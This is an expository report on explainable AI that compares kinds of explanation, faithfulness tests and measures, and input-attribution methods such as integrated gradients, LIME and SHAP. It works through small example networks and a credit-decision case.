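# Explaining black-box deep learning: source-oriented, representation-oriented and logic-oriented explanations compared

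## What do the three kinds of explanation explain?

Deep learning makes computer programs by training them on examples instead of writing their rules by hand. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic controlled by a great many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the network's answers on the examples are good. Such networks read medical scans, translate between languages and write computer code, but their answers come without reasons. For example, a network that reads a head scan may output only "haemorrhage, 0.93".

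Early AI systems mostly ran on rules that a person could read. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, link the demand for explanations to the move from these systems to deep networks, and their count of publications shows interest spreading through research only from 2017. The field that tries to meet this demand is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its explanations fall into three kinds. Source-oriented explanations show which parts of the input and which training examples an output came from. Representation-oriented explanations describe what the numbers inside the network encode. Logic-oriented explanations describe the rules or steps that lead from input to output.

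### Units, layers and activations

The building block of a neural network is the unit. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a standard textbook, gives the example of a unit with inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and bias 0.5. The weighted inputs and the bias add up to 0.87. Perhaps the most common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With ReLU, the activation is therefore also 0.87.

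Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. Any layer between input and output is called a hidden layer, and its activations form a vector, which is a list of numbers. A classifier has one output unit for each possible answer, and a final formula called softmax turns the output values into probabilities that sum to 1. A language model is also a classifier, whose possible answers are the tokens (words or fragments of words) that could come next. Large language models use a more elaborate design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets the activations at one token depend on those at other tokens.

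Two networks small enough to follow by hand will serve as examples throughout. Each has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a hidden layer of two units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Network A outputs h2. Network B outputs h1 − h2.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Network A: h2 | Network B: h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
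| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So network A computes "both on" and network B computes "at least one on". Jurafsky and Martin use the same two hidden units with a different output, h1 − 2h2, to compute "exactly one on". Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute this function. Such a unit can only separate inputs with a straight line, and no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. The hidden layer gives (0,1) and (1,0) identical activations, and a single line can then separate them from the other two inputs.

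### Training and gradients

A person chose the weights of networks A and B. In a real network, the weights start as small random numbers and training changes them. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. This loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0.

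The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which records for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with the function L = c(a + 2b) at a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, where L is −10. The gradient with respect to b is −4, so raising b by 0.01 lowers L by 0.04. An algorithm called backpropagation finds such numbers for all the weights at once by working backwards from the output, and each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

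new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The program repeats this over the whole set of examples, usually many times. Gradients are also useful after training. With the weights fixed, the same calculation can measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel or word of the input. Several explanation methods start from this measurement.

### Why a network with every weight visible is still a black box

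Anyone who has a trained network can print all its operations and parameters, and *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that this always explains the network completely. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, the paper gives about 50 million learned parameters and about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Checking one operation a second without stopping would take more than three hundred years. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) concludes that, for all but the most trivial problems, a printout of weights and activations is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

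Another problem, besides length, is that it can be hard to say what a hidden unit is for. This is easy for h2 in network A, because its formula makes it 1 exactly when both inputs are on, but nobody designed the hidden units of a trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. It also describes units that respond strongly to several concepts with no connection a person can see, so going through the units one at a time does not yield a list of meanings.

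A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose computation they cannot follow, even with all the weights. People also use the term more narrowly, for a system whose owner keeps the internals private. Publishing the weights would let people see inside such a system, but it would do little to help them follow how the model gets from input to output.

Any usable explanation of a large network therefore has to leave out most of the computation. Gilpin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and completeness. An interpretable explanation is simple enough for a person to understand in familiar terms, and a more complete one lets someone anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. Following earlier work by Herman, they warn that human judges prefer simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on human approval may build persuasive systems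 instead of transparent ones. An explanation that people like can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what the model does.

### Data, encoding and steps

Sheh and Monteath discuss a military robot whose image recogniser mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heat map laid over the photograph could mark the pixels that the answer depended on. The people in charge would also want to know how training had produced the mistake, because that may suggest what other mistakes the robot will make and how to fix it. Sheh and Monteath thought in 2018 that researchers had largely forgotten explanations based on training. Both explanations are source-oriented. They point to data, either the pixels the network receives when it answers or the training pictures that shaped its weights earlier.

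A representation-oriented explanation of the same mistake would describe what the intermediate layers encode, for instance whether the activations for the turtle encode "metal" or "trigger". A logic-oriented explanation would describe how the network got from the pixels to "weapon", perhaps as a rule about certain textures and edges or as a trace of which units fed which.

The small networks show that these are separate matters. In both A and B, h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 is 1 when both inputs are on, so any correct account of what these hidden units encode applies to both networks. But A and B give different outputs for two of the four possible inputs. All of the difference comes after the hidden layer, and only an account of the steps would include it. Neither network has any training examples.

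Larger networks have the same gaps between kinds of explanation. Barez and colleagues observe that scores for parts of the input show which parts matter but not how the model processes them, and that methods for tracing behaviour to training data do not examine the internal computation. A probe, a small model trained to read a property off a layer's activations, can detect a feature without revealing the computation that uses it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. Even a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out some task, may be only one of several mechanisms at work.

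### One output or the whole model

An explanation of a single output is local, and an explanation of how the model behaves in general is global. All three kinds of explanation can be local or global. For network A on the input (1,0), a local explanation is that x1 + x2 − 1 is 0, so h2 and the output are 0. A global explanation is that the network outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Both explanations are true, but only the global one covers the whole table, including the bottom row.

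A local explanation is often the only feasible one for a large model. Gilpin and colleagues argue that even when a network is too complex to describe as a whole, a simple approximation of its behaviour near one input can still make sense. But that approximation may not hold for other inputs. Sheh and Monteath note that when an explanation comes from observing a model's inputs and outputs, the only way, in general, to find where it fails is to try more inputs. They distinguish local from global explanations by purpose. "Justification" concerns a specific decision or group of decisions, while "teaching" is meant to convey how the system behaves more widely, for example how far an attribute would have to move before the decision changed.

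### Where the labels come from

The terms source-oriented, representation-oriented and logic-oriented come from *Survey on Explainable AI* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2023), which uses them for three aspects of any explanation rather than three kinds of explanation. The source is the explanation's basis, which may be objective, such as a patient's clinical symptoms, or subjective, such as a doctor's knowledge. The representation is its form, which may be visual, like a heat map; symbolic, like a graph, a sentence or an if-then rule; or a hybrid. The logic is the relation it covers, which may run from input to final output, from the model's internal structure to the output, or between correlated items, such as successive inputs. The survey found that most methods deal with the relation between input and output, and very few with the other two.

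In this report, the three labels name what is being explained: the data, the model's internal encoding, or the steps it follows. This changes how some methods are classified. LIME scores the parts of an input by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of that input. Yang and colleagues list it among visual methods when they sort by representation, and among input-to-output methods when they sort by logic. Here it is source-oriented, because it gives a score for each part of the input and no account of the steps in between. Yang and colleagues treat if-then rules as a symbolic form of representation, whereas here they are logic-oriented. These definitions are preferable because each label goes with a claim that can be tested against the model: that the output depended on this data, that these activations encode that property, or that the network follows these steps.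 "Visual" and "symbolic" describe how an explanation is presented, which doesn't determine whether it is true.

Gilpin and colleagues had earlier proposed a division closer to this one. They compare a network to an ordinary computer program. Explaining the network's processing is like tracing the program as it runs, and shows why a particular input leads to a particular output. Explaining its representation is like describing the program's data structures. They add a third class, explanation-producing systems, which are networks whose design makes them easier to explain. Some of these learn to attach a "because" sentence to their answers.

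Gilpin and colleagues' representation class corresponds well to representation-oriented explanation. Their processing class is broader than any of the three kinds compared here, since it includes LIME and heat maps as well as decision trees and extracted rules. A heat map marks pixels, while a decision tree gives the tests and the order in which they apply. Sheh and Monteath make the same distinction, separating explanations of which attributes a system used from explanations of how it used them. Gilpin and colleagues' scheme does not include training examples, and its class of explanation-producing systems groups networks by design, regardless of what their explanations are about.

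Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent division in the position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, data attribution scores each training example, and component attribution scores each internal part of the model, such as a unit or a layer. They argue that the three differ mainly in what is scored, because the techniques are largely the same. One technique is to disturb something and watch the output, for example by covering part of an image with a grey square, retraining the model without one example, or corrupting the internal activations and restoring them one at a time. Another is to compute gradients. A third is to fit a linear model to the results of many disturbances, as LIME does for parts of the input and a method called datamodels does for subsets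 of the training data.

Source-oriented explanation consists of feature attribution and data attribution. A 2021 taxonomy by Sun and colleagues, described in *DeformAr* (2025), also treats the two as related. It sorts methods by whether they trace behaviour to training examples, to parts of the test input, or to links between the two. Component attribution fits less neatly into this report's scheme. A high score for a unit means that the unit matters to an output, but it doesn't show what the unit encodes or what part it plays in the steps of the model's computation.

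Zhang and colleagues argue against keeping the three fields separate, because any one kind of attribution can miss what another would catch. For example, scores for the input may not show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while examining its components reveals a group of neurons that encode a biased pattern. In response to the objection that the fields have done well separately, Zhang and colleagues grant that separation is convenient, since each field has its own related methods for comparison. Data attribution can be compared with other ways of choosing a small training set, and component attribution with other ways of deciding which parts of a network to prune.

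## What makes an explanation faithful, and how is that measured?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. If developers train an extra component on human-written explanations and use it to give a reason for each of a model's answers, the reasons will read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge who consults a model about a defendant's risk of reoffending may mistake the stated reasons for the real ones.

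They argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. A heat map could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the sensible-looking maps would accompany the right answers, but the maps would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise distinguishes utility, meaning how much an explanation helps its user, from both plausibility and faithfulness.

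Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it will go wrong for some inputs, and they consider it unproductive to reject methods over single counterexamples. They would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

### Five kinds of test

Nobody has a correct account of a large model's reasoning to check an explanation against, so researchers use indirect tests. Sun notes that these tests rely on different assumptions. The five general kinds are removing parts of the input, changing activations, retraining the model on changed data, randomising the model, and using models with known workings.

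A removal test deletes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important. If an explanation marks the word "terrible" as the reason a film review was classified as negative, deleting that word should make the output less negative. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume the parts of the input contribute independently. Networks A and B break this assumption, because the effect of x1 depends on whether x2 is on. The tester must also either replace the deleted part or close the gap, and either choice can affect the result.

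Ablation applies the same idea inside the network. Zero ablation replaces an activation with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, since 0 has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer patching, which copies in an activation from a run on another input. To find where a language model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and then runs the Colosseum prompt with one layer's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that layer carries information about the landmark. Ablating the layer could also change the answer by destroying something more general, such as the information that the sentence is in English.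 Patching preserves that information because both prompts are in English.

The direction of patching determines what it tests. Copying activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original tests whether a component is necessary for the original answer, while copying from the original into a run on the altered prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Restoring one component has no effect if the answer needs two together, and disrupting one has no effect if another is enough to produce the answer. Large models do contain such redundant components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that become active when a researcher disables the usual ones, and cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. In such cases, ablation makes a component look less important than it is.

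Patching one component at a time also leaves open how components interact. Suppose that patching an attention head raises the model's preference for the right answer by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether the head would still add 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Take two components with activations a and b, where a is normally a0 and the network computes b as ma + c. Now take any hypothesis about how the output depends on a and b, and add this term to it:

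(a − a0)(b − ma − c)

If a researcher patches only b, then a = a0 and the term is 0. If the researcher patches only a, the network recomputes b as ma + c and the term is again 0. Single patches therefore cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, though their predictions may differ widely when both components change. Kadu and colleagues changed both components for an earlier and a later head in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They call this result exploratory, but it suggests that single-patch results in that circuit still largely hold when both heads change.

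In removal tests, a model may do badly on a damaged input only because the input looks strange, and retraining addresses this weakness. A method called ROAR deletes the parts of every example that the explanation scores highest, trains a new model on the damaged examples and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on damaged examples, a fall should reflect lost information. But the new model isn't the one that the explanation was about. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) adds that ROAR can only judge large sets of explanations together, not individual ones. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports another problem, which a later method called ROAD exposed. The shape of the deleted area can reveal the class, as when a bird-shaped hole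 shows that the image contained a bird. For explanations based on training examples, the corresponding test retrains models on random subsets of the data and compares their outputs with those predicted from the explanation.

Randomising the model tests whether an explanation depends on anything the model learned. If a method gives much the same result with random weights in place of the trained ones, the result reveals little about training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which probes read properties with high accuracy even from randomised representations. A random network still passes on some information about its input, contrary to the test's assumption that it has nothing to find, so it is best used as a baseline that the result for the trained network has to beat. An explanation that beats this baseline depends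 on the trained weights but may still describe them wrongly.

Researchers can check an explanation directly when they already know how the model works. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) mention transformers compiled from programs and partly artificial models with known circuits. They planted extra pathways in four ordinary language models to check whether an intervention had worked through the model's own mechanism. With all such models, a method may succeed on a mechanism that a person built but fail on those that training produces.

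### Inputs and activations that never occur in normal use

Jain, Salman and colleagues point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that pixels can't simply be removed from a picture, so testers often black them out. One of their examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is a photograph of a flatworm with regions missing. The image classifier ResNet-50 mislabelled it as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, whether the missing regions were the most important, the least important or chosen at random. The classifier was apparently responding to the pattern of blanks, so a removal test on this picture would show a large effect for almost any explanation. A vision transformer, which processes a picture as a series of patches, kept its answer or gave a reasonable alternative.

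Hase and colleagues object to such tests because the size of the change in output depends on things that have nothing to do with what the model learned. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder for a hidden word. Every altered input is now the same lone placeholder, which never occurred in the training data for this task. The model's output for it, and therefore every importance score, depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. Hase and colleagues think the usual complaint, that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was odd, doesn't go far enough. For a given trained model, they argue, there is no ambiguity, because the tester replaced part of the input and that changed the output.

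Hase and colleagues' solution is to add training inputs in which most of the words are hidden. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. It works only for someone who can train the model, and the explanations are about the model trained this way.

Activations have the same problem. On the input (1,1), networks A and B both have h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Zero ablation of h2 gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, a pair that no input produces. This does no harm in network A, because the output depends only on h2 and falls to 0, an ordinary value. Network B's output becomes 2, which it never gives in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. An unnatural activation is harmless to many claims about a network if the later computation ignores what is unnatural about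 it. It can mislead if it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this happens. Four activations feed three ReLU units, and the network predicts class A if the units' outputs have a positive total. Class A inputs give totals of 0.25 or 0.5, and class B inputs give 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activations of one class B input raises its total to 0.5. This flips the decision to class A, as a researcher would expect if the added difference were the direction that encodes the class. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is 0 for every natural input of either class.

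Liu and Chen looked for the same effect in real language models, from GPT-2 small to models with 7 billion parameters. They planted pathways that were silent on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their normal range. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them. One method they tested learns from the model which direction in its activations changes the answer when swapped. On a task with the pronouns "he" and "she", planted pathways supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of this method's successes, as long as the pathways pushed individual units out of range. Distrusting activations that lie far from natural ones did worse than guessing on this task, because the interventions that worked through planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations.

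It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task for one kind of intervention that deliberately avoided the genuine signal. Liu and Chen's detector is much less reliable when each unit stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural, so the low figures don't rule out hidden pathways that use such combinations.

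### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Most measures of faithfulness for input explanations quantify some kind of removal test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three well-known measures. Let s(x) be the model's score for its answer on input x, and let R be the set of input parts that the explanation selects.

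Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the answer suffers without the selected parts. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the selected parts support the answer by themselves. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every part a number. It compares the change in the score that the numbers predict with the change that occurs:

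Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of numbers in the explanation, and I lists how much the tester lowers each input. φ·I multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results. Lower infidelity means the explanation is more faithful.

In this example, networks A and B both output 1 for the input (1,1), and the explanation is "x1". Removing an input means setting it to 0, which is a normal value for these networks, so removal doesn't create unnatural inputs.

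| | Output without x1 | Output with only x1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A ("both on") | 0 | 0 | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |
| Network B ("at least one on") | 1 | 1 | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |

The explanation "x1" can mean either that the output needed x1 or that x1 was enough to produce it. The first meaning is faithful to network A, where x1 is necessary but not enough, and the second is faithful to network B, where x1 is enough but not necessary.

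Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Their example is a model with four inputs, all on, and a score of 20. Switching off one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two inputs with the highest numbers in the explanation.

| Explanation | Numbers for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
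|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| E2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| E3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. E1 exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two inputs alone produce a score of only 1, so it has the worst sufficiency.

Some researchers test an explanation by checking whether its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that methods designed to have this property pass automatically.

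### Three choices behind every measure

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the designer of such a measure must choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one number. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison and records the fall in the score. The area over the perturbation curve also records falls in the score, but it removes the regions of an image step by step, from the highest-ranked down, and averages over the steps. Infidelity judges each response by the squared error of a prediction. Faithfulness correlation combines its results by calculating the correlation between predicted and actual changes.

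Network B shows that an explanation's infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. On the input (1,1), switching off either input alone leaves the output at 1. If the tester makes only these two changes, the numbers (0, 0), which treat both inputs as irrelevant, have an infidelity of 0. But switching off both inputs makes the output fall to 0, which (0, 0) fails to predict. No pair of numbers correctly predicts the effects of all three changes.

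Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree because an explanation such as "x1" is underspecified. It could mean that the answer depends on x1 or that x1 is enough for it, and the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern its use have to settle which is meant. Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that the disagreement is measurement error, and the examples above support them, since all the values are exact. They also deny that researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do with fairness. In their view, everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour. Their analysis covers only input explanations and tests that leave the model unchanged, so it doesn't apply to ROAR. The choice between the two directions of patching is nevertheless very similar to the choice between the two meanings of "x1".

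### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit decisions in the United States. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They start from the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant. They then switch factors such as credit history from the reference's values to the applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order, and average each factor's effect on the score. The lender gives the factors with the largest averages as its reasons.

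Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a notice is a good guide to the choice of reference. A notice should show applicants where they fell short of approval, so the reference should be someone close to the approval line. The bank's method permits such a reference, although its illustration used a favourable profile set at the 75th percentile of every factor.

They find less guidance on factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice that gives the top two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would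 give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it would overlook some factors that matter. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither factor any weight for it. Such a penalty behaves like network B, while one that applies only when both factors are bad behaves like network A. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for the two cases, but they ask anyone who uses the bank's ranking to justify it in terms of the notice's purpose.

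### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs published a stricter definition in August 2026. They define faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, with two requirements. The first is agreement, which means that for every intervention in the set, the change the explanation predicts must be close to the change that occurs.

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

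The other requirement is validity, which means that the model's training must have covered the altered inputs or activations that the interventions create, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Agreement resembles low infidelity, except that it limits every error instead of the average. Validity rules out tests like the one with the flatworm. Shanklin and colleagues' framework has no such condition, so it allows comparison inputs absent from the model's training data. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the usual methods for explaining a finished model don't guarantee faithfulness. Input scores that rely on unfamiliar blanks violate validity. Gradients violate agreement because the effect of a tiny change need not predict the effect of removing a word, and probes violate it because a network can hold information without using it. Guide Labs' own language model is trained to fill in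 hidden words, so inputs with hidden words are normal for it.

Validity may be stricter than necessary. The vision transformer gave reasonable answers for the flatworm with regions missing, so some models can handle gaps without special preparation. But a tester has to check this for each model, and Madsen and colleagues want training to guarantee it. Their definition also suits the kind of model their company builds. Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until such a model passes the same tests as any other.

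Madsen and colleagues' definition still requires someone to choose the interventions and the tolerance, and those choices depend on the explanation's purpose. In network B, the numbers (0, 0) exactly match the effect of switching off either input alone, but not the effect of switching off both. If training had covered all four possible inputs, each of these interventions would be valid. A lender using the definition would therefore still have to decide whether to test an applicant's factors one at a time or together.

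## Which parts of the input did the output depend on?

Input attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The parts may be pixels, words, entries on a loan application or whole documents in a prompt. Most of these scores depend on comparing the input with one that lacks the part, so these methods, like removal tests, must make an assumption about how to represent a missing part. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that no method is free of such assumptions.

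### Occlusion and gradients

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and measures how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image networks by sliding a patch across the picture. If f(x) is the network's score for its answer on input x, then:

occlusion score of a part = f(x) − f(x with that part covered)

Covering part of the input approximates removing it, so a black patch and a blurred one can give different scores. Each score takes one run of the network.

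The plain gradient needs no covering:

gradient score of input i = ∂f/∂xi

Backpropagation computes these scores for all inputs in a single pass. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change in an input and uses no reference value to represent the input's absence, so it can differ greatly from the effect of removing the input. For example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) is 0.993 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0, but its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has nearly flattened out by that point.

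Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that if two inputs differ in one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature should get a score other than 0. The gradient fails this requirement whenever the function is flat at the input. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input's value, which implicitly compares the input with 0, but it fails at the same inputs. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, which makes heat maps less speckled.

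### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that measures the gradient all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

score of input i = (xi − x′i) × average of ∂f/∂xi along the straight line from x′ to x

In practice, a program moves from the baseline to the input in equal steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results for each input feature. It then multiplies each average by that feature's change from its baseline value. Between 20 and 300 steps usually give an error below 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. In the example above, the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 0.993, so the input gets credit for the whole change.

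The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness, because each small step changes the output by the gradient times the step, and these changes add up to the total change. If the computed scores don't add up to this total, the program needs more steps.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. For text, they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) with zeros. The output at the baseline should be close to 0, but that isn't enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that a classifier's score for "elephant" became 0. If that photograph were the baseline, the pixel scores for a picture of an elephant could partly reflect the microscope.

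With a black baseline, any black pixel in the picture gets a score of 0, because xi − x′i is 0, however much the network relies on that pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which replacing a baseline of zeros with the average input could reverse the sign of most scores. Other possible baselines are a blurred copy of the picture or a random sample of training examples, with the scores averaged over the sample. None of these is the correct baseline in general. Each explains a different change in the output, so a heat map means little to a reader who doesn't know which baseline was used.

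### Shapley values, LIME and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the parts of the input. As in the Wells Fargo method for choosing reasons for refusing credit, a part's score is its average effect on the output over every possible order of adding the parts, starting with none:

φi = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

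Here n is the number of parts, S ranges over every set of parts that excludes i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a version of Shapley values called SHAP. It proved that, among methods whose scores add up to approximate the output, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the scores account exactly for the output. Second, a part that is absent from the input scores 0. Third, a part's score does not fall if a change to the model raises that part's contribution, or leaves it the same, in every combination of parts.

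This proof takes v(S) as given, but there are several ways to define the output when some parts are absent. A program can set the absent parts to a baseline. It can fill them with values from randomly chosen examples and average the outputs. Or it can average only over examples that match the input on the parts that are present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the last way, but simplify the calculation by assuming that the parts are independent, which makes it the same as the second method.

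The difference matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model's output is x1, and half the data points are (0,0) and half are (1,1). For the input (1,1), random filling gives the scores (0.5, 0), correctly assigning no importance to x2. Matching gives (0.25, 0.25), because x2 determines x1 in the data. However, random filling runs the model on (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur in the data. Janzing and colleagues have argued for random filling in almost all cases, since matching confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer matching for risk management, because they distrust outputs for impossible inputs. Random filling is better for learning what a model uses, provided that the model's outputs for the unusual combinations are sensible.

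Shapley values can also differ from integrated gradients with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, at (1,3) with baseline (0,0). On the straight line between these points, x1 is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because changing only one input from its baseline value leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

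Exact Shapley values require the output for all 2^n sets of parts, which is generally infeasible for more than about 20 parts. A program can sample random orders instead, or it can use a regression based on LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes its altered copies of the input by switching off random parts, and the simple model it fits to the network's outputs is a sum:

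g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + … + φnzn

Here zi is 1 if part i is present in the copy and 0 if it is absent. The fitted φ1 to φn are the scores, and they minimise:

sum over copies of π(z) × [f(copy) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and the complexity penalty Ω(g) keeps the number of scored parts small. For photographs, the parts are patches of neighbouring pixels, and LIME fills an absent patch with the average colour of its surroundings. For text, it removes the word.

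Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and found the weights that make the regression produce Shapley values:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

Here s is the number of parts present and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts from n. With four parts, a copy with one or three present has a weight of 0.25, and a copy with two has a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite when all or none are present, so g must match the network exactly in those two cases. This version, called Kernel SHAP, has no complexity penalty and in practice uses a sample of copies.

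### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

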